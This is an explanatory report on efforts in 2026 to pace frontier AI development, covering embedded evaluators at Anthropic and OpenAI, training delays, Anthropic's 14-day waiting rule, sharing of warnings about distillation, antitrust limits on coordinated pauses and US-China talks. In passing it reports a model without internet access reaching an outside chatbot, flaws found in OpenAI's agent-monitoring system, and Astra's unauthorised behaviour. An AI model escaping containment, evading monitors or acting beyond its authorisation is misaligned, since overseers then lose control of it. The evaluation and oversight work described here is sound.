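METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably keep operating without Anthropic's goodwill. The consulting firm Accenture has more to lose, because Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work and the two companies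 have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's most striking findings came from a separate project that started before the embedded programme. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. They saw internal surveys, training compute figures and test scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their report at length.

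The report, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic employees rated themselves up to 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as without AI. METR treated those ratings as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

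So Amodei was calling for a slower pace while his company, Anthropic, was moving at twice its former speed. Outsiders could not have established the speedup from public models alone, because the clearest evidence for it came from models Anthropic had not released.

The terms were stricter than those of the embedded programme because Anthropic could redact anything. The report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

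That is a good reason to keep methods secret, but a rival checking whether Anthropic has kept a promise to slow down needs only a yes or no from someone it trusts. METR published this report a week after it stopped collecting data. If it reported a broken promise that quickly, a rival would have little time to fall behind. The embedded team could provide such answers under its current terms, which let it publish findings on company practices without Anthropic's approval.

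### OpenAI's version

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigate on site for a total of six days. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Employee-like access would have been a large improvement.

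On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, reinforcement learning being the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo's agreement is the closest to METR's at Anthropic, since both involve a team of six:

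| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing, from October 2026 | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share anything outside a few closed categories | OpenAI approves staff in advance and must hear of substantive talks with anyone else |
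| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What staff say | Covered by the same rules | Apollo must confirm it independently or get OpenAI to attest to it |

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

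The narrow scope is a bigger problem for pacing than the lack of Slack access. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four assessors good choices but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the evaluators' main job in Amodei's plan. If OpenAI promised to delay a training run by two months, nobody in the programme would be assigned to check that it did.

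OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation, ostensibly over how they shared information with outside collaborators. All three regard the new programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had asked colleagues why OpenAI was still bargaining with outside auditors over small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly promised that access. The published terms support their view, although the researchers may have a grievance against the company. OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House accord, whose terms are much less demanding than what Altman asked for.

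Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has not fully kept the promise either. He attributes this mostly to intellectual property, which makes real employee-like access expensive and annoying even for a company with nothing to hide.

### What the companies held back

Anthropic and OpenAI have each announced several delays:

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
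|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Until 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of the model GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |
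| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to build more capable ones | 14 days |

OpenAI's halts followed specific failures or warning signs. On 7 August it decided that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It told the White House that it would delay the release, as Axios reports in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That month Senator Bernie Sanders reminded OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a letter that each had once promised to stop if it could not control its models. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to "halt further development" at the critical level until it had strong safeguards. It partly honored this promise by pausing some training and keeping its largest run on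 hold, but it continued smaller runs.

The September halt came after a model that was supposed to have no internet access reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI used AI agents to look for more ways out and found flaws in almost every remaining service that connected its training systems to the outside. When it resumed, it cut off internet access during frontier training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The pause therefore had a concrete benefit, but OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough. Three weeks after training resumed, METR reported that two outside researchers had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring agents.

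OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", and that the company had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour (NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026)).

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November in the second part of his essay and said that no particular incident had prompted it. Anthropic wants the time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

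Google seems to have carried on as before. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans, counts four frontier models in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to slow. xAI and Meta have agreed to outside audits under the White House accord, but neither appears to have announced a training delay or an embedded evaluator.

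### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's waiting period is the most original of these measures. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

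How much a wait slows a company depends on how much the new model would speed up research, because researchers keep using the old model during the wait. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days sets the company back by w × (1 − 1/s) days. If it would speed up research by 20% compared with its predecessor, a 14-day wait sets the company back by a little over two days, and a 90-day wait by 15. If it would double the speed of research, the delays rise to 7 and 45 days. So the rule slows a company only a little while each model is a modest improvement, and more when AI starts to improve itself quickly.

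The wait also limits how many generations of models a company can build in a year, if each has to wait before it can help build the next. The limit is 26 with a 14-day wait, and between four and six with a wait of 60 to 90 days. In practice there would be fewer, because training takes time too. At today's pace neither limit matters much. But Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst who supports pacing, extrapolated from recent release dates to a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. His extrapolation is crude, but if development approached that speed, even a 14-day wait would slow it a lot.

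Companies could get around the rule in at least two ways. They could classify capability research as safety work, since many methods for controlling a model also make it more useful. They could also release a series of small updates and argue that none of them advances the frontier. techtrenches.dev makes the first objection and adds that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. An embedded evaluator could examine such decisions, but would have to review a great many research projects.

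### Whether anyone can check the delay, and what it costs

The same critic asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the training delay happened. Outsiders had not seen the original November date and will not see pretraining begin. Anthropic had also decided on the delay earlier than the headlines suggested. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, it told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It listed this among the risks to its business, because safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

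Supporters can answer that a company faces legal risk if it lies in a prospectus. The critic accepts this and believes that Anthropic did postpone something. But although the prospectus supports the claim that Anthropic chose to wait, it would not show whether the company could have been ready in November anyway. Big technical projects often run late, and a company could present an ordinary delay as restraint. OpenAI's halts have no comparable legal backing, because Altman put off its stock market listing for the year, so the company has not had to describe the halts to shareholders in a prospectus.

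Evaluators could settle the question more directly. METR's November report gives the months in which Anthropic finished training three unreleased models: July, August to September, and September to October. So METR could presumably also confirm when the next run starts and whether internal plans had really set it for November. The dates also show how limited the slowdown has been, since Anthropic finished training the last of those models at about the time of Amodei's first essay or soon after.

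Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the pace of progress has doubled, as METR estimated, six weeks of work at Anthropic now produces about as much progress as 12 weeks did in 2024 and 2025. But Anthropic is delaying only pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. It can keep improving its existing models in the meantime, so it loses less than six weeks of progress.

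Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay did no financial harm. The delay did not badly affect sales either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

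OpenAI has published more about the burden of its measures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's new security rules have caused significant expense and delays to frontier research, and that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers. A permanent burden of this kind may slow a company more than a two-week pause. It also gives the company a reason to cut back quietly once public attention fades, so evaluators would need to check for that too.

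Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that ad hoc decisions to slow down were a good first step, but the frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Anthropic's 14-day rule is predictable, and METR could probably verify it. OpenAI's halts are neither predictable nor verifiable, because they depend on what goes wrong and on OpenAI's own view of when it has fixed the problem.

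### The race to the top and its limits

Amodei writes that the "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for recruits, customers and good press, works best for a company that is ahead. He admits that this creates a tension, because getting ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Embedded evaluators are a fair test of this idea. Altman promised them the same day as Amodei, and OpenAI signed its first agreements about two months later, though no law required it to. But OpenAI used the same name while giving evaluators less access than Anthropic did. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has evaluators, but only specialists read the rules on who may talk to whom, so a company gets most of the credit for a weaker version. The slowdown itself has spread even less. OpenAI paused in August, before Amodei's essay and for its own reasons, and Google has not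 announced a comparable pause.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic has to build frontier models itself to raise other companies' safety standards, which pushes its rivals to go faster too. If even the best safety practices are far from adequate, as he believes, the improvement in standards doesn't justify the added speed. The strength of this objection depends on how much Anthropic has sped up the race, which nobody can measure because there is no comparable industry without Anthropic. He also suspects that some applicants praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

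The mechanism is weakest across borders. Chinese developers rarely compete with Anthropic for the same recruits, and few of their customers choose a model because of an American company's safety record. Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's proposals, which offered China little. He asked for tighter chip controls and warned that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead if American companies slowed down too much. Berkowitz observed at the time that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

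### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Sacks had accused Anthropic of this long before the essay, in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI chief. He said that its co-founder Jack Clark was hiding a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the two sides really disagreed about how powerful AI would get.

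Sincere people can still propose rules that protect their own company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that only companies with large legal teams could comply with Amodei's plan, and that it does nothing to keep regulators honest. The first complaint has some force for audits and embedded evaluators, which cost a small developer a larger share of its budget. It has less force for the waiting period, which applies to a company when it advances the frontier and so would hold back the leaders and give followers time to catch up.

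Amodei's position on other laws also counts against the charge. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted convenient regulation would more likely ask for a single federal standard that protects it from stricter state laws and from liability.

Late on 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know that the calls for pacing were a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. This is a reasonable test of sincerity, though it fits poorly with his other argument, that slowing down lets China catch up. Anthropic has partly passed it. It began a delay before any law required one, but its own waiting rule is much shorter than the one it wants for everybody. OpenAI had paused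 some training before he asked. Neither company has shown that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its place to Google, and Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as "a complete solution".

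## Sharing information and coordinating pauses among rival companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided on their 2026 delays alone. The second step of Amodei's plan would have rival companies agree on limits. That is harder because each company has to trust the others and American law forbids many agreements between competitors. Neither problem is severe when the companies only warn each other about outside threats, which they already do.

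### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum as a non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists these six companies as the Forum's members. The list includes neither xAI nor any Chinese developer. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research.

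In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats to frontier models and vulnerabilities in them. A vulnerability might be a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, and a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's. Sharing is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details about how it works. Outsiders don't know how many warnings the members have exchanged or whether members report their own failures. They can't tell, for example, whether the other members heard about Gemini's break-ins of May 2026 before the public did.

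### Keeping copiers out

The clearest known use of the Forum is against outsiders. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share information about Chinese developers that distilled their models.

Distillation can look much like ordinary paid use to the company being copied, because the copier just sends many questions. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo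 to a congressional committee.

These figures count requests, so they don't show how much the copying improved the Chinese models. Only the companies hold the account records, and they have an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic used its findings to argue for chip controls, and Amodei also asked for measures against unauthorised distillation in his September essay, according to The Indian Express.

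Sharing information helps because a copier can spread its requests over several companies. Suppose a campaign targets three companies, and each has a 40% chance of noticing it. Without sharing, the chance that all three find out is about 6%. If they always warn each other, it is about 78%. The real gain is probably smaller, because companies that look for the same signs will miss the same campaigns. Companies also can't take back answers that a copier has already collected, and a customer they ban can return under another name. A copier can turn to a company outside the Forum, or to a model whose weights anyone can download, though it will usually learn less from a weaker model.

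Sharing warnings about attempts to copy models needs little trust. No member gains by leaving the others unprotected, because a cheap copy of Claude also competes with ChatGPT and Gemini. In the repeated game, the payoff from defecting (T) is no greater than the payoff from mutual cooperation (R), so members don't need to monitor each other. A member could receive warnings without sending any, but this would do the others little harm.

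The arrangement gives the members leverage over Chinese developers. But as far as anyone has reported, it offers those developers nothing in return for behaving more safely. So, like denying them chips, it protects a lead without giving the developers a reason to slow down.

### A plan for pausing together

A joint pause asks much more, because a company may have to stop work over something a rival found. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out the most developed plan for one in September 2023. It has five steps:

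1. Developers or outside testers check every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models it has already released, and publishes no related research.
3. The developer or a third party tells the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
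4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only once they have met certain safety thresholds.

Participants could not release the weights of frontier models, because nobody can restrict access to weights that others have downloaded. To check compliance, the plan suggests whistleblower programmes or a third party with the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings.

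Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail an evaluation and which other models count as similar. The second question may be harder to answer. A rival that doesn't want to pause will say that its model works differently, and someone would have to compare the two designs to settle the matter. Anthropic withholds details of its model architecture even from METR.

A company that pauses alone after finding a danger loses ground to its rivals, which gives it a reason not to test thoroughly. Under the plan, its rivals pause too, so it has less reason to avoid testing. But each company must also pause when another company fails a test. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 67%, so a company that joins is more than three times as likely to have to pause that year.

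Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In practice, developers have not taken the third step. When OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 because of its Astra model's hacking ability, no rival announced a matching pause.

The plan for coordinating pauses has four versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause: public pressure, a contract between developers, an auditor they all use, or a law. American competition law treats these versions very differently.

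### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so the courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. The section applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to slow down does not violate it, even if it hopes others will follow.

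Courts treat a few kinds of agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. If three bakeries agree to bake less bread, a court will not consider whether they had a good reason. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A court would probably allow the same bakeries to test their flour together for contamination.

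Safety has been a poor defence in US antitrust law for agreements that limit competition. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers could not argue that it was too dangerous in their field. An AI company that defended a joint pause by citing the dangers of racing would be making much the same argument.

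Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. Courts have also made exceptions. In a 1984 case about college sports, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on output, because teams cannot compete without some agreed rules. But the analogy is weak, because AI companies can compete without agreeing on a pace of development.

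**Sharing warnings and test results** is the legally safest of the activities the companies have discussed. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that warnings about model vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents can resemble that kind of sharing. Warnings about distillation probably resemble it too, as long as each company then decides for itself which accounts to close.

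Sharing test results carries more antitrust risk if the results reveal how good a company's next product is or when it will appear. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only those already on sale. Felstead suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that the companies may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators.

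Under a 1993 statute that Congress extended in 2004, courts apply the rule of reason to organisations that develop technical standards. A shared method for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen would probably be lawful. A rule that no company may release such a model until it passes further tests is legally riskier, because it affects when products reach the market.

**Agreeing to delay training.** This looks most like the bakeries' agreement to bake less bread. Felstead's analysis of the four versions of the 2023 plan comes to roughly this:

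| Version | What makes a developer pause | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with other developers | High, because a court may find it illegal in itself |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with one auditor, who notifies every developer if any model fails | Lower, but one company's failure still stops the others |
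| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | None for a pause that the law requires |

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that wording matters too. A promise to slow down together looks much worse to a court than a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own schedule, though the second promise would not slow anyone down.

The law therefore discourages the features that make a promise believable. Felstead points out that a firm commitment, notice to rivals, verification and consequences for cheating would all help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. An agreement like the earlier example, in which developers slow down once companies with 60% of frontier compute have signed, would be very easy to prove. An embedded evaluator could tell rivals whether a company had kept its promise without revealing the company's plans, but the promise would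 still be an agreement.

### The lawsuit over the September endorsements

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They say the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) notes that the alleged harm is to paying subscribers.

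The complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver for some conversations, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, which they cite as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

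The case looks weak on the central question of whether the companies agreed to anything. None of the endorsements gave a date or an amount. Competitors can act alike without breaking the law, and these companies did not act alike. OpenAI and Anthropic held back different things at different times, and Google announced no comparable pause. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be a remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That shows direct contact, but Lehane was talking about safety work and did not mention a common pace.

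Even a weak antitrust case can deter companies from pausing together, because their lawyers have to weigh the risk of a lawsuit before any judge decides whether the pause was reasonable. Plaintiffs who win get three times their losses. If a joint delay cost ten million subscribers $5 of value each, the companies would owe $150 million if they lost. State attorneys general could also bring their own cases.

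### The waiver and other remedies

Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Felstead had already proposed several other remedies:

- **Amend the law on joint research.** The 1993 statute guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint ventures and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could allow temporary restrictions tied to a specific danger, under a public process that officials can review.
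- **Copy the cybersecurity exemption.** In 2015 Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law. It could do the same for information about dangerous AI models.
- **Issue new guidelines.** The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. A new version could say which safety work they consider acceptable.
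- **Review plans in advance.** Companies can already ask the Justice Department how it views a specific proposal.

The last two are the quickest, but they protect companies least. They describe what the federal agencies intend to do, and courts may find them persuasive, but they do not bind private plaintiffs or the states. New guidelines would not have stopped the four consumers from suing. No American exemption would protect AI companies from competition authorities in Europe, where they also sell their models.

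The waiver has opponents in both parties and within the industry. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chair of the FTC, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He thinks they want barriers that keep newcomers out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

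*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, adds that the evaluators are too close to Anthropic. It says that METR gets part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, so the charge is stronger against Accenture. Such ties would matter much more for a mutual auditor, because its findings could stop a rival's work.

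According to Fortune, Amodei responded to similar criticism in August by saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. A pause gives followers time to catch up, but it would also save the leaders a lot of money on training, and competitors with no interest in safety might want it for that reason alone. Regulators could look at whether a pause has a specific trigger, an end date and a public record, because they can't rely on motive to tell a pause for safety from one meant to save money.

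Some critics say the companies don't need a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argues that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Lehane also saw no need for a waiver for the three companies' safety talks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, finds that existing law allows more cooperation than the debate suggests. They are probably right about sharing warnings and much joint testing, but that doesn't help companies that want to agree on a slower pace.

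The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, and the most common view was that guidance would be enough. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the antitrust agencies have the authority or expertise to trade off competition against safety, which would be a problem for guidance as well as for an exemption.

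### What the government has done so far

The Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into cooperation between competitors on 23 February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies were still working on new guidelines in July. In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said officials were considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer, but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

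*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and the regulators by early October. Koenig describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations. Lawmakers had already questioned even the narrow version, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Neither an exemption nor new guidance on AI safety appears to have followed by mid-November.

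The regular meetings under the White House accord do not reliably protect companies, because the accord is voluntary and a company gets reliable protection only when the law requires it to act. Felstead therefore thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that orders developers to stop at set danger thresholds, though it is also the least likely solution in the near term. Such a statute would also bind American companies that refuse to join a voluntary pause.

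## US-China understandings on military AI and AI incidents

An American statute can't reach Chinese developers or the Chinese military, so the two governments have to negotiate with each other. So far they have agreed on very little. In 2024 they said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. In November, by the American account, they agreed that AI should not launch major military actions by itself.

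### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, but each government reported it in its own summary of the meeting.

The United States, Britain and France had already promised more in 2022, in a paper for a conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's members. They said they would keep humans in control of every action critical to *informing* or carrying out a decision about nuclear weapons. Suppose a president sees a warning from an AI system that missiles are almost certainly on their way and will land in ten minutes. The president still decides, which is consistent with the Lima statement, but nearly all the grounds for the decision come from the AI system. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence'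 or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that this is the more realistic danger. Current AI can speed up a crisis and flood leaders with more information than they can absorb, while a human remains formally in charge.

Nobody can verify either promise. Inspectors would have to study the software and procedures that carry warnings up to a leader and launch orders down. Nuclear states guard these closely, because an enemy who understood them could try to block an order or fake one. An inspection's findings could also soon be out of date, since a software update the next day could remove the human step. Even with full access, inspectors might disagree about whether an officer with thirty seconds to confirm a machine's recommendation really controls the decision.

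A state may keep the promise anyway because it would gain little by breaking it. Few leaders want to hand their most important power to a machine, and a mistaken launch would bring retaliation on their own country whatever the other side had promised. The promise can therefore hold without monitoring, like the warnings that AI companies share about distillation. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that nuclear specialists asked why they should discuss AI at all when they had so many other problems. Their question suggests that they had no secret plan to automate the launch decision.

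A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders has more to gain from automation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to send launch orders even if Moscow had been destroyed. Russia has not joined the Western pledge or made one like the Lima statement. China and the United States may also drift away from the Lima statement without deciding to break it. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the statement an important point of agreement but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

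### The September agreement

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these did not lead to a regular series. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, calls the Geneva meeting a cautious but meaningful step. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

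Two months later, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advised keeping the new talks modest. They wanted the two sides to exchange technical practices on shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, and to leave out export controls. They also wanted each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, citing the stalled Geneva meeting as the reason.

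Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, held a first session in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. After the visit each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the main passages of both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
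| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |
| Duty to report one | Not stated | Not stated |

The texts are close enough that officials must have negotiated them together. The clearest difference is over Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reports, and kept writing "AI".

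This could matter if the American government defines "SI" narrowly. Trump had asked officials for a definition within 60 days. If theirs covered only the most advanced models, the Chinese government would count a hospital shutdown caused by a cheap, older model as an AI incident, but the American government would not count it as an SI incident.

The agreement may also be weaker than the one the United States first proposed. On the Monday before the summit, Bessent said the United States had suggested a "notification mechanism", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). That term suggests that each side has to report certain events. The published texts instead promise a "communication channel", which can exist without requiring either side to respond.

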